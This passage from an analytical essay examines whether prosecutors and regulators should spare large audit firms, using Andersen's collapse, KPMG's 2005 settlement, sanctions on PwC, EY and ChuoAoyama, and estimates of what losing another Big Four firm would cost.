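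The indictment did not necessarily cause 95% of the departures. Many companies choose their auditor in the spring, and changing firms halfway through an audit is awkward, so some clients that had lost faith over Enron may have waited to leave. CNN (2002) reported that the SEC would go on accepting Andersen's audits if clients obtained assurances about quality controls and staffing. But the SEC also made leaving easier. Clients that wanted to leave could file unaudited accounts and supply audited ones within 60 days, according to a CNN (2002) broadcast the next day. This option reduced the harm Andersen's exit would do to its clients, but probably also sped up the exit. The SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, did not seem to foresee a collapse. In the SEC's *Pitt Statement on Andersen Indictment* (2002), he said any effects "are expected to be temporary".

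Andersen was also in serious trouble before 14 March. The Las Vegas Sun's *Reforms may be too late* (2002) quotes Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman who was overseeing Andersen's reforms, as saying that week that the firm faced "a run on the bank because everyone else is running". Deloitte and Ernst & Young had ended merger talks with Andersen because of its liabilities, according to a newspaper report that Brickey cites. Enron's investors were suing Andersen for huge sums.

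An article from the Mises Institute argues that the indictment was already widely expected by March and the fatal moment was 28 January, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that prosecutors would seek a charge. The client counts don't fit this date well. The compiler of the Associated Press figures said in early March that losses had been normal until two or three weeks earlier. But fear of a charge may well have influenced the large companies that left just before the announcement, so one cannot attribute all the early departures to Enron alone.

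The charge probably turned a slow loss of clients into a fast one. Without it, Andersen might have survived, perhaps as a smaller firm, or the lawsuits alone might have ruined it. Buell called the firm "already gravely wounded", though as one of the prosecutors he had a reason to think so. He also thought auditors were especially vulnerable to criminal charges because they sell their reputation for honesty. Other kinds of company often survive being charged, and the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff later found that convictions rarely destroyed public companies.

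### Conviction, closure and reversal

After deliberating for seven days, the jury reported that it could not agree. The judge told the jurors to keep trying, and three days later, on 15 June, they found Andersen guilty. The firm told the SEC the same day that it would stop auditing public companies by 31 August. Of the 722 clients that had already left, the *Los Angeles Times* counted 609 that had gone to one of the other four large firms and only 55 that had gone to a smaller one. By the end of August, Andersen's US workforce had fallen from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000.

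The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction on 31 May 2005. Its reasons concerned the unusual charge. When Andersen's staff shredded the Enron files, destroying documents in this way was not itself an offence. Prosecutors therefore charged the firm with "corruptly" persuading its employees to do it, as Hasnas, in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, explains. The Court found that the judge had given the jury faulty instructions:

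- The jury could convict even if Andersen honestly believed that its conduct was lawful.
- It did not have to find any dishonesty. An intention to "impede" the government's fact-finding was enough, which could cover innocent behaviour.
- It did not have to connect the shredding with any particular proceeding that Andersen had in mind.

The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without declaring Andersen innocent, so prosecutors could in principle have tried the firm again. Congress had also changed the law in 2002, so prosecutors could now charge similar shredding directly. But the firm had only about 200 employees left, who mostly handled claims against it. A successful appeal could not bring back its clients, so a mistaken prosecution of an audit firm may be impossible to correct.

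### The policy on charging companies

Federal prosecutors work from written guidance on when to charge a company. One factor they may consider is "collateral consequences", meaning the harm a prosecution would do to people who were not to blame. Eric Holder, then Deputy Attorney General, issued the first version of the guidance in June 1999. It mentioned disproportionate harm to shareholders and employees, so the prosecutors who charged Andersen were already free to consider such harm.

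In January 2003, seven months after Andersen's conviction, Thompson revised the guidance in *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* (2003). He noted that prosecutors would charge the organisation itself only in a minority of cases, and added harm to pension holders and the public to the list of consequences. In other ways he made the guidance tougher, telling prosecutors to look harder at whether a company was really cooperating and allowing them to count it against a company if it paid the legal fees of employees under suspicion.

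That provision on legal fees was controversial, and a later Deputy Attorney General largely withdrew it in a 2006 revision (McNulty, *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*). Successive officials had issued the principles as memos until 2008, when the Department of Justice put them into the manual that binds all federal prosecutors. The 2008 version (Department of Justice, *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*) has a separate section on collateral consequences.

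The current version, the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, discusses deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements in its section on collateral consequences. It calls them "an important middle ground" between dropping a case and convicting the company. (In a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors do not file a charge.) In March 2026 the department released its first corporate enforcement policy to cover all its criminal cases, which rewards companies that report their own misconduct. The law firm Robins Kaplan says the policy preserves the older principles. According to AGG's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, prosecutors using their discretion under the policy must still consider the collateral consequences of a conviction.

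The guidance has no special rule for auditors and doesn't need one, because prosecutors can consider the public harm from a shortage of auditors along with lost jobs and pensions. They could weigh harm to innocent people both before and after the Andersen case, so the wording of the policy does not explain why KPMG was treated differently.

### KPMG's tax shelters and the agreement of 2005

From 1996 to 2003, according to the charges, KPMG sold illegal tax shelters to wealthy people who wanted losses of at least $10 million or $20 million to offset their income. Clients paid a percentage of the loss they wanted. KPMG and outside law firms supplied opinion letters that falsely described the transactions as genuine investments. One shelter depended on sham loans, and at least one bank never paid out the money. The shelters created at least $11 billion in false losses and cost the government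 at least $2.5 billion in tax, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005).

KPMG also failed to register the shelters with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, as the law required. *Ethics Case Study* (Elam, 2010) describes an internal memo from 1998 that put the maximum penalty for not registering one of the shelters at $14,000 for every $100,000 in fees. Breaking the rule would have been profitable even if KPMG had been certain to be caught. KPMG was clearly weighing a sanction against its profits, but the sanction was weak because the law set it low, and there is no sign that KPMG was counting on regulators to protect it from closure.

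On 29 August 2005 prosecutors filed a conspiracy charge against KPMG and promised to drop it after 31 December 2006 if the firm met their terms. KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to:

- pay $456 million, made up of $100 million in civil fines for the unregistered shelters, $128 million in fees it had earned from them, and $228 million for taxes that the IRS could no longer collect because KPMG had been slow to hand over information
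- close two practice areas, one of which gave tax advice to wealthy individuals, and stop selling pre-packaged tax products
- accept Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman, as an outside monitor for three years, followed by two years of monitoring by the IRS
- cooperate with the investigation of individuals

If KPMG broke the agreement, the government could prosecute it for the original conspiracy.

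KPMG survived the $456 million payment, although it was just above $454 million, Talley's lowest threshold for the collapse of a large firm. The payment alone might not be enough of a deterrent, because a firm that expected to earn $128 million and to pay $456 million if caught would profit on average unless its chance of being caught was above 28% (128 ÷ 456). KPMG's total cost was higher, because it also lost two lines of business and faced lawsuits from its clients.

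KPMG's experience also suggests that filing a charge need not make clients leave en masse. Its clients learned of the charge and the settlement on the same day. Investment Executive reported that the SEC's chief accountant, Donald Nicolaisen, immediately said the misconduct was "outside KPMG's audit practice" and did not require SEC action. Andersen's clients, by contrast, had to decide whether to stay while a trial was pending, and a conviction would end the firm's right to audit them.

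A judge dismissed the charge against KPMG in January 2007. Sixteen former partners and two other people still faced charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*. Judge Lewis Kaplan had already ruled that the government violated the constitution by pressing KPMG not to pay the former partners' legal fees. In July 2007 he dismissed the charges against 13 former employees, according to CBS News' *Taking Stock Of Corporate Scandals*. An appeals court upheld the dismissals in 2008. That December, a jury convicted three of the remaining defendants and acquitted a fourth.

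### Whether the number of firms mattered

Explaining the decision on the day of the settlement, Gonzales (2005) said in *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference* that convicting an organisation can affect innocent workers and "can even have an impact on the national economy". He did not mention Andersen or the number of audit firms. His remark about the economy may have alluded to the shortage of auditors, but it would also apply to the collapse of any large employer.

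Commentators were more explicit. In June 2005 the Associated Press' *KPMG admits illicit conduct in tax case* described Andersen's "specter" hovering over the negotiations and noted that five large firms had become four. Elam, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a debate inside the Justice Department about whether an indictment would destroy KPMG, and tells teachers that the department appeared not to want to bring down another large accounting firm. He also cites a *Journal* article from the same month headlined "SEC Weighs a 'Big Three' World". The headline suggests that the SEC was thinking about the number of firms, but the Justice Department, not the SEC, decided whether to prosecute.

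Prosecutors would probably have considered sparing KPMG even in a less concentrated market. They reportedly debated whether the firm would collapse if charged, which could have worried them even if there had been twenty large audit firms, because thousands of people would still have lost their jobs. Prosecutors also made deferred prosecution agreements in other industries, including one in June 2005 with the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, which had plenty of competitors. Andersen got one over Colonial Realty in 1996, when there were six large audit firms, and the prosecutor's reasons included possible harm to innocent employees.

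The two cases differed in several other ways:

| | Andersen, 2002 | KPMG, 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charge | Persuading staff to destroy evidence | Conspiracy to defraud the IRS |
| Part of the business | Audit | Tax advice |
| Did the firm admit wrongdoing? | No | Yes |
| Large audit firms at the time | Five | Four |

KPMG's admission may be enough to explain the different outcomes, especially if Buell is right that Andersen could have had a deferral. The firms' histories probably explain less. Andersen's was worse, but KPMG had paid $22.5 million in April 2005 to settle an SEC case over its audits of Xerox. Two cases are too few to show how much weight prosecutors gave to the loss of a fifth firm.

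### The cases for and against sparing KPMG

The best argument for the settlement with KPMG is that a prosecutor can't control how much damage a charge does. Andersen faced a maximum fine of $500,000 but lost its entire business, though most of its 28,000 US employees had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. The settlement brought in far more money, closed the practices at fault and left KPMG's audit business running. Prosecutors could still charge the people who had designed the shelters. Convicting KPMG might also have left only three firms to audit the largest companies.

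Chang and Evans make a broader case against indicting companies. They argue that juries often get complex financial cases wrong and that an indictment can ruin a company long before a court corrects the mistake, so even innocent companies will settle. This is a fair worry about Andersen, whose jury nearly deadlocked, but a weaker one about KPMG, which admitted that its opinion letters were false and that its staff had deliberately hidden the shelters.

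Buell gives the best reason for prosecuting. He argues that if a firm and the government cannot agree on a settlement, prosecutors must be willing to bring charges despite the consequences, or companies will face no credible risk of criminal liability. Andersen's history supports him. Prosecutors spared the firm in 1996 without requiring it to admit anything, even though its staff had destroyed documents, and five years later its staff were shredding again. This is some of the most direct evidence for premise 6, that firms take less care when they expect leniency, although nobody has shown that Andersen's partners were counting on a second deferral.

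KPMG's conduct was also serious by the department's own standards. According to the charges, it went on for years, and senior leaders approved it despite warnings from the firm's own tax experts. The IRS commissioner, Mark Everson, said prominent firms set the standard for everyone else, which is a reason to punish them more heavily. The prosecution of individuals, which should have made up for leniency towards the firm, mostly failed, because prosecutors had pressured KPMG over legal fees.

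Given what prosecutors knew in August 2005, the settlement still seems the better choice, because KPMG had admitted its guilt and the offences did not involve its audits. But KPMG probably accepted such demanding terms partly because it had seen Andersen collapse three years earlier. A firm that no longer believed prosecutors would indict it could hold out for much milder terms.

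## Whether a large firm survives severe punishment

Most convicted companies stay in business, and several large audit firms have survived suspensions and bans. The claim that a severe sanction may destroy an audit firm (premise 3) therefore needs more support than Andersen's collapse, although that collapse persuaded many lawyers and officials that a criminal conviction kills a company. The closest parallel to Andersen is a Japanese firm that closed within a year of its suspension, but a new scandal contributed more to its closure than the suspension did.

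### How convicted companies fared

Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, used a public database of convicted organisations and found that no publicly traded company failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives figures from a draft of the study. Of 51 convicted companies, 36 were still listed on the same exchange and had not merged or changed their names. Another 11 had merged with or sold themselves to another company on good terms. Four had failed, but Markoff did not think a conviction caused any of these failures.

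A sample of 51 rules out a high risk of failure but not a modest one. If convictions destroyed 6% of companies, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no such failures among 51. The sample is also not random, because prosecutors in this period offered deferred prosecution agreements to many large companies, partly because they feared that a conviction would ruin them. The companies they convicted were probably better able to survive a conviction than the ones they spared.

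Markoff's sample includes no audit firms. The Big Four are partnerships with no publicly traded shares, as Andersen was, so Andersen's 2002 conviction does not count against the finding. Audit firms also depend more than most companies on a licence and a reputation for honesty. The SEC rule that bars convicted auditors from practice covers any felony, as an SEC judge noted in a 2014 decision, so a conviction over tax shelters could have threatened KPMG's audit business too.

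Markoff wanted prosecutors to ask whether a conviction would threaten a company's core business, and to reserve deferred prosecution agreements for companies where it would. Most audit firms would qualify. His study is a good reason to prosecute more banks and manufacturers, but it offers little evidence about auditors. The few cases in which a regulator suspended or restricted a large audit firm are more useful.

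### Japan's suspension of ChuoAoyama

ChuoAoyama was PwC's affiliate in Japan and one of the country's four large audit firms. Its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years, and ChuoAoyama partners knowingly approved the false accounts. On 10 May 2006 Japan's Financial Services Agency ordered the firm to stop most audits required by Japanese law from 1 July to 31 August (*Disciplinary Actions against an Audit Firm and Certified Public Accountants*). The agency also revoked the registrations of two partners and suspended a third for a year.

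*Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) reports that financial circles in Japan had expected a modest fine. The agency imposed a suspension instead, but timed it for the quietest part of an auditor's year. Most Japanese companies end their financial year on 31 March and have published their accounts and held their shareholder meetings by the end of June.

Skinner and Srinivasan traced what the firm's 469 listed clients did next:

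- 155 appointed a new auditor and did not come back. About 50 of them chose Aarata, a smaller firm that PwC set up at the same time and presented as the better one.
- 199 hired a temporary auditor for the two months and then returned.
- 99 had no auditor at all for the two months and then returned.
- Nine had already been using two auditors and dropped ChuoAoyama. The data for the other seven were incomplete.

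ChuoAoyama and PwC lost about a quarter of these clients, not counting those that moved to Aarata. The loss was worse for ChuoAoyama itself, because bigger companies were more likely to leave. Toyota and Sony both went to Aarata. In the year to March 2006, ChuoAoyama's clients made up 24.2% of the total market value of the listed companies in the study. A year later the old firm, renamed Misuzu, had 11.7% and Aarata had 8.8%. By this measure, Misuzu kept only about half of ChuoAoyama's business, while PwC's two firms together kept about 85%.

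Most of the clients that left PwC went to another large firm. The three other large firms had 93 more listed clients than the year before, and all the smaller firms together had 11 more.

ChuoAoyama lost few clients to the scandal alone. It had 471 listed clients in the year the fraud came to light and 469 a year later, after prosecutors had searched its offices and indicted three of its auditors. Clients began to leave in large numbers only when the regulator announced the suspension. Skinner and Srinivasan think they left because they took the order as a sign that the whole firm's work was poor. They found that none of the clients that moved outside PwC in 2006 kept any of the partners who had signed their previous audit report, so companies were not simply following their auditors to a new employer. They also accept that the suspension may have driven clients away for reasons unrelated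 to quality. A company that had to find a temporary auditor had already done much of the work of switching. On either explanation, the suspension harmed the firm far more than the loss of two months' fees did.

The suspension put pressure on the audit market, but the market kept working. Japanese law requires a company to have an auditor at all times, yet the agency admitted it was not sure every client could find a temporary one, and it does not seem to have enforced the rule. The accountants' professional body urged other firms not to poach ChuoAoyama's clients. The clients' share prices hardly reacted. Across eleven events in the scandal, including the announcement of the suspension, they did worse than the market by an average of 0.15% a day. If the regulator had suspended the firm in April or May, when companies needed signatures on their annual accounts, the damage would surely have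 been greater.

The suspension ended on schedule, and no more clients left that autumn. In December 2006 another client, the securities company Nikko Cordial, turned out to have serious accounting irregularities. PwC announced in February 2007 that Misuzu would close, although some Japanese newspapers attributed the decision to Misuzu's own managers. Misuzu finished that spring's audits, then transferred its staff and clients to other firms. This time many clients followed their auditors. Among those that moved to ShinNihon, the EY affiliate, 53% kept at least one of the partners who had signed their reports two years earlier. Of Misuzu's last 303 listed clients, only 49 are known to have gone to smaller firms.

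Skinner and Srinivasan argue that the firm could have survived the suspension. Partners did not leave when clients did, most clients came back, and nobody seems to have expected the firm to close until the Nikko Cordial scandal. They compare the suspension to the SEC's action against Andersen over Waste Management, which damaged Andersen but did not threaten its existence. This seems right, but the suspension probably made the closure more likely. By December 2006 Misuzu had lost half its business by value, and PwC already had a replacement firm with the best clients, so PwC had much less to lose by closing Misuzu than a year earlier.

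### PwC and Evergrande in China and Hong Kong

PwC Zhong Tian, PwC's mainland Chinese firm, was the country's largest audit firm by revenue when Chinese regulators punished it. It had audited the property developer Evergrande for 14 years and approved accounts that overstated revenue by almost $80 billion in 2019 and 2020. Some of the developments Evergrande counted as finished were still empty land when investigators visited them, according to ABC News' *China hands PwC a 6-month ban and fine*.

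In September 2024 the finance ministry suspended the firm for six months, closed its Guangzhou branch and took 116 million yuan in fines and confiscated fees. The securities regulator took another 325 million yuan. The total of 441 million yuan (about $62 million) was roughly 5.6% of the firm's 2022 revenue, which is very large for an audit penalty. China had previously suspended only part of a Big Four firm, in 2023, when it closed Deloitte's Beijing operations for three months and fined the firm $31 million over audits of Huarong, a state-owned asset manager.

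PwC told its clients to expect a six-month ban starting as early as September, according to The Irish Times' *PwC China braced for 6-month ban over Evergrande audit*. The firm assured them that its staff would keep working and could sign their 2024 annual reports when the ban ended in March. Bank of China brought its half-year results forward by a day, to 29 August, and had already hired EY for its annual audit. The article did not treat the ban as a threat to the firm's survival.

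Many clients left anyway, before the penalty arrived. By the time of that report, PwC had lost at least two-thirds of its accounting revenue from companies listed on the mainland. A Chinese rule probably explains much of this, because it stops many of these companies from using an auditor that the authorities have sanctioned in the past three years. Even a six-month suspension would keep PwC from auditing them for three years, so they had reason to leave early. PwC could afford to lose them because mainland-listed and state-owned companies supplied only a minority of its revenue. It concentrated on keeping Alibaba, Tencent and other clients with foreign listings.

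PwC Zhong Tian has survived its suspension, but its losses continued afterward and it is now a much smaller firm. According to an AI-generated digest accompanying Caixin's *PwC’s Evergrande Crisis Deepens With Record Hong Kong Settlement and Criminal Probes* (2026), the firm went from 107 mainland-listed clients to fewer than 30. Its revenue was 5.77 billion yuan in 2024, more than 1 billion yuan less than in 2022, and its staff in China fell from over 20,000 to about 13,000. The digest also says the firm cannot work for state-owned companies until about March 2028.

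PwC's separate Hong Kong firm then lost more than 20 major clients, including the insurer AIA, in May and June 2025, before Hong Kong's own regulators had punished it. In April 2026 the audit regulator fined it HK$300 million and banned it from taking new clients for six months. The securities regulator also made it set aside HK$1 billion ($120 million) to compensate Evergrande's minority shareholders, although PwC did not admit liability. Engagement partners from both firms face criminal investigations on the mainland.

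The compensation may be harder for the Hong Kong firm to bear than the ban. Partnerships pay out most of their profits each year and keep little cash, and the Caixin digest suggests that insurance will cover only tens of millions of Hong Kong dollars. The rest may have to come from current and former partners or from PwC's global network. A loan from the United States saved EY's Hong Kong firm from bankruptcy after liquidators of two failed companies demanded $230 million from it in 2009 and 2010.

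### Bans on taking new clients

A new-client ban is milder than a suspension because the firm can keep its existing clients. The SEC imposed one on Ernst & Young in 2004, after charging that the firm was not independent when it audited PeopleSoft, a software company, because the two also had a profitable business relationship. The SEC's *Order Granting Motion for Expedited Entry of Final Order* (2004) barred Ernst & Young from accepting audits of new SEC-registered clients for six months. The firm also had to repay about $2.2 million in fees and interest and hire an outside consultant to check its reforms. A blog post, *Ernst & Young gets hammered*, cites a *New York Times* report that this equalled the longest such ban on a leading firm, which was imposed in 1975 on Peat Marwick, a predecessor of KPMG.

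Companies immediately asked the SEC who counted as a new client. Its chief accountant, Donald Nicolaisen, replied in *Regarding the Initial Decision In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2004) that the order was meant to discipline the firm and "not to punish registrants". Ernst & Young could not even negotiate with new clients during the ban. But it could keep a client that merged with another company if the client was the surviving business for accounting purposes. It could audit a new fund if it already audited the other funds in the group and hiring a second auditor would be a significant burden. It could also take an existing private client through a stock market listing if Ernst & Young's chief executive and another senior partner swore that the firm was independent. The ban did not apply to the firm's foreign affiliates.

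Ernst & Young did not appeal, and it joined SEC staff in asking for the order to take effect at once. It probably would not have done so if it had thought the ban might destroy it.

Germany imposed a longer ban on EY in April 2023. The payments company Wirecard had collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist, and EY had approved its accounts for years. The German audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from new audits of "public interest" companies. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* notes that the ban exempted contract renewals. APAS also fined five current and former employees. According to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023), it did not formally decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently. That question affects how much the firm might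 owe in court.

*EY banned over Wirecard work* (The Paypers, 2023) reports that EY had lost several large audit clients by the time of the ban. The ban came nearly three years after Wirecard's collapse, so clients that wanted to leave over the scandal had probably had time to do so. The lawsuits may be a greater danger to the firm. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that Germany's highest civil court ruled in October 2026 that a test case on behalf of investors was inadmissible, and that the investors' lawyers now plan to resume the individual claims that had been waiting for it.

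The number of clients a firm would forgo under a new-client ban depends on how often companies change auditors. UK figures allow a rough estimate. The Big Four audit about 305 of the FTSE 350 companies, or 76 each on average, and 29 companies changed auditor in 2024. A firm that normally won a quarter of those contests would gain about seven clients a year, so it would forgo about four during a six-month ban, or 5% of its total, and about 15 during a two-year ban, or 19%. ChuoAoyama, by contrast, lost a third of its listed clients, including those that went to Aarata, after a suspension of only two months.

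These bans can therefore hurt a firm without much risk of closing it. But they also leave companies looking for a new auditor with one fewer firm to choose from, when conflicts of interest may already have ruled out others. The SEC imposed a similar ban on S&P in 2015, when it barred the agency from rating one type of debt for a year.

### The order to suspend all four Chinese affiliates

In January 2014 an SEC judge, Cameron Elliot, ordered a six-month suspension of the Chinese affiliates of all four large audit networks. SEC staff had wanted a permanent ban. The firms had refused to hand over their working papers on Chinese companies the SEC was investigating. They said Chinese law forbade it, and China's securities regulator had told them not to.

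The firms argued that nobody could replace them and that their clients would lose their US listings. The judge gave this argument "little weight" and also thought it was wrong. He listed five smaller firms that had audited Chinese companies and produced their papers without complaint, and a sixth that had done at least one adequate audit, but he conceded in a footnote that one of the five would no longer be a suitable replacement. Ropes & Gray's *US Administrative Law Judge Suspends Chinese Affiliates of Big Four Accounting Firms* (2014) estimated that more than 130 US-listed Chinese companies might need new auditors, along with many multinationals with operations in China. The judge showed that smaller firms could do this kind of work, but not that they could take on so many clients at short notice.

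Ropes & Gray expected companies to look for ways around the suspension, such as using firms from the same networks in Hong Kong or Singapore. The networks might also have transferred Chinese staff to those firms for six months, because the order did not apply to individual partners.

The suspension never took effect. The firms appealed, and the SEC meanwhile began to receive the documents through the Chinese regulator. In February 2015 it settled with each firm for $500,000, without a suspension (SEC, 2015). The law firm Simpson Thacher (2015) told clients that the settlement would not affect companies that used these auditors as long as the auditors complied.

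This case can't show whether the firms would have survived, but more than 130 companies were still using them over a year after the SEC brought its charges. Andersen's clients left within weeks of its indictment, but they had four other large firms to go to. The Chinese companies had nowhere obvious to go because all four networks faced the same charge, and that charge did not suggest that the audits were bad. The settlement gave the SEC a threat it could carry out more easily than the judge's order. If one firm withheld documents again, the SEC could automatically bar that firm from certain audit work for six months and leave the other three to take its clients.

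### What seems to decide survival

| Firm | Sanction | Clients lost | Where they went | Did the market keep working? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChuoAoyama, Japan, 2006 | Two-month suspension of most statutory audits | 155 of 469 listed clients | About 50 to PwC's new firm, most others to the other large firms | Mostly, but 99 companies had no auditor for two months |
| PwC Zhong Tian, China, 2024 | Six-month suspension, 441 million yuan fine | Mainland-listed clients fell from 107 to under 30 | Bank of China to EY; no full breakdown | Apparently; many clients moved before the suspension |
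| PwC Hong Kong, 2026 | Six-month new-client ban, HK$300 million fine, HK$1 billion compensation | More than 20 major clients, before the ban | Hong Kong's financial regulators moved to Deloitte | Existing clients could stay |
| EY Germany, 2023 | Two-year new-client ban, €500,000 fine | Several large clients, before the ban | No full breakdown | Existing clients could stay |
| Ernst & Young, US, 2004 | Six-month new-client ban, $2.2 million repaid | No reliable count | No reliable count | Existing clients could stay |
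| Big Four affiliates, China, 2014–15 | Six-month suspension ordered, then replaced by $500,000 each | None had to leave | Not applicable | Suspension never took effect |

Only ChuoAoyama closed, after a second scandal. Time-limited sanctions have therefore been much less likely to close a firm than Andersen's history would suggest. But regulators chose most of these sanctions with the firm's clients in mind, and may have chosen mild ones because they feared the consequences of anything harsher. The cases support a narrower version of premise 3. A large audit firm can survive a severe penalty if its clients have a reason to stay, but may not if they expect it to lose its licence permanently.

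Outcomes differ most clearly between sanctions that let a firm keep serving existing clients and sanctions that force those clients to make other arrangements. All three firms banned from taking new clients stayed open, and most of their known losses came before the bans. Both firms that served full suspensions lost a large share of their listed clients.

The length of a suspension seems to matter less than its dates. ChuoAoyama's two-month suspension began just after the annual reporting season, and PwC Zhong Tian's six-month suspension ended in time for it to sign the next year's reports. A two-month suspension during the reporting season could do more harm than a six-month one outside it, because a listed company can wait for many of its auditor's services but not for the signature on its annual accounts.

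Advance notice reduces the harm to a firm's clients but also helps them leave. It gave PwC's Chinese clients time to publish results early or find another auditor. A firm probably benefits more from a definite end date to its punishment. Andersen's clients had no such date, but ChuoAoyama's knew that the firm could resume work on 1 September, and about two-thirds of them returned.

Other rules can turn a limited sanction into a much heavier one. PwC seems to have lost more mainland clients because of China's three-year rule than it would have from the suspension alone. The SEC's rule on convictions similarly made a conviction more serious for Andersen. A regulator that wants a firm to survive should check these rules before choosing a penalty, and may need to waive some of them. In terms of the earlier deterrence model, the chance that a firm exits depends on the form of the sanction as well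 as its cost to the firm. A regulator may therefore be able to impose a heavier penalty than the model suggests if it leaves the firm's existing audits alone.

Global networks can help a firm through a crisis with money and people. PwC sent senior auditors from the US and UK to reform ChuoAoyama, and EY's Hong Kong firm received an American loan. But a network mainly wants to protect its own name and its international clients, which may be easier without the troubled firm. Japan's regulator suspended ChuoAoyama for two months and then let it reopen as Misuzu. Samuel DiPiazza, PwC's chief executive at the time, later said of Misuzu, "In Japan we shut that firm down."

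## What the loss of one more audit firm would cost

Losing one of the Big Four would cost US listed companies a few billion dollars, according to the most detailed estimate, which is a large sum for the audit industry but a small one for its clients. Nearly all of Andersen's larger clients had moved to another big firm by the end of the year it closed. Whether the next closure would do great harm (premise 4) depends mostly on risks that are harder to measure. Investors might panic over late accounts, and some companies, particularly banks, might find no eligible auditor among the remaining three firms.

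### Putting a price on one fewer choice

A company that loses its auditor has to settle for its second choice. In *Competition in the Audit Market* (2015), Gerakos and Syverson estimated how much this would cost US listed companies. They modelled each company as choosing among several audit firms and allowed the Big Four to differ from one another.

Most companies keep the same auditor for years, so the researchers needed events that made companies choose again. According to Chicago Booth Review (2014), they used Andersen's closure, along with mergers between clients that left audit firms with spare capacity. They estimated from those choices how much a client would pay to keep the option of hiring its current auditor.

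Economists call the gap between what a service is worth to a customer and what the customer pays "consumer surplus". Suppose an audit is worth $5 million to a company and costs it $4 million, which leaves a surplus of $1 million. If the auditor closes and the next best firm's audit is worth $4.6 million at the same price, the surplus falls to $600,000. The company is $400,000 worse off even though its fee has not changed.

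In the simplest models of this kind, called logit models, a company's expected loss is

−ln(1 − P) ÷ α

Here P is the probability that the company would have chosen the firm that closed, and α measures how strongly companies react to price. The loss is 0.29 ÷ α if P is 25%, and 2.3 ÷ α, eight times as much, if P is 90%. So a closure hurts loyal clients far more than nearly indifferent ones. This fits the study's finding that losing EY would do more harm than losing Deloitte, although Deloitte was bigger. Clients such as Walmart and News Corporation had stayed with EY when they could probably have paid less elsewhere.

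Gerakos and Syverson revised their figures between the first version and the published article:

| | 2013 version | 2015 article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value lost by clients | $1.2–1.8 billion | $1.4–1.8 billion |
| Rise in audit fees, per year | $300–500 million | $470–580 million |

The estimates are ranges because the effect depends on which firm closes. PwC's closure would cause the largest loss of value, about $1.8 billion. Chicago Booth Review described the lost value as a yearly figure, but the article's own summary describes only the fee rises as annual. US public companies paid a total of $11 billion in audit fees in 2010. The lost value equals 13 to 16% of that total, and the fee rises equal another 4 to 5%.

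The fee estimate is also based on Andersen's closure. Audit fees in an industry rose by 0.15% for each percentage point of the industry's assets that Andersen had audited, and the effect lasted until at least 2010. If Andersen had audited 20% of an industry's assets, fees there would have risen by 3%.

Over time, the fee rises could cost clients more than the loss of choice. If the rises continued forever, their present value would be about $9 billion to $12 billion at a 5% discount rate. But most of that money would go to the partners of the surviving firms, so the loss to the public, which is what a regulator should care about, would be smaller.

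Gerakos and Syverson also estimated the cost of forcing companies to change audit firms every ten years, a policy the PCAOB was then discussing in public hearings. They put the lost value at about $2.7 billion. By this measure, regulators were willing to consider a policy that would cost more than the loss of a Big Four firm.

However, the model leaves out the harms that worry regulators most, those from disruption to capital markets if three firms could not do the work of four. It also covers only the audit fees of US public companies, although about 22% of what these companies paid their auditors in 2012 was for other services. A small market reaction could cost far more than everything in the table. A 0.1% fall in share prices would cost investors $10 billion for every $10 trillion of shares. But the estimate may be too high if the people who know a client's business move to its new auditor,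 as many did when Misuzu closed in Japan.

### Where Andersen's clients went

In *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) traced 1,085 of Andersen's public clients that changed auditors between October 2001 and December 2002.

| Client's total assets | Clients traced | Share that went to the Big Four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over $5 billion | 86 | 99% |
| $1–5 billion | 185 | 97% |
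| $500 million–1 billion | 116 | 96% |
| $100–500 million | 317 | 92% |
| Under $100 million | 381 | 71% |

Of the 86 largest former Andersen clients that GAO traced, only the telecommunications company Global Crossing chose a smaller firm, Grant Thornton. The 147 clients that went outside the Big Four hired 52 different firms and had average assets of $309 million, compared with $2.5 billion for those that hired a Big Four firm. GAO traced fewer than half of the roughly 2,400 public clients Andersen had when prosecutors charged it. Any companies that struggled to find a new auditor would be missing from the table.

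More than nine in ten of the clients that had left Arthur Andersen by mid-June 2002 already had a new auditor, and the SEC's filing extension gave the rest more time to find one.

Evidence on the quality of the new audits is much weaker. GAO found no research that linked the shrinking number of firms to changes in audit quality, and experts disagreed about whether quality was rising or falling. By 2008, company officials told GAO that audits had improved, and some credited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron. That law changed auditing so much that it was hard to isolate the effect of losing Andersen.

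The evidence on speed and price from Andersen's closure therefore counts against premise 4. A second closure would be harder to absorb because fewer firms would share the work. If five equal firms become four, each survivor must take on 25% more work, but if four become three, each must take on 33% more. In a ProMarket article, the journalist Francine McKenna argued that three firms would probably be unable to take in the clients, work and employees of a fourth. The survivors might manage the extra work by hiring the closed firm's staff, who would need jobs, but hiring would not remove conflicts of interest.

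### GAO's verdicts in 2003 and 2008

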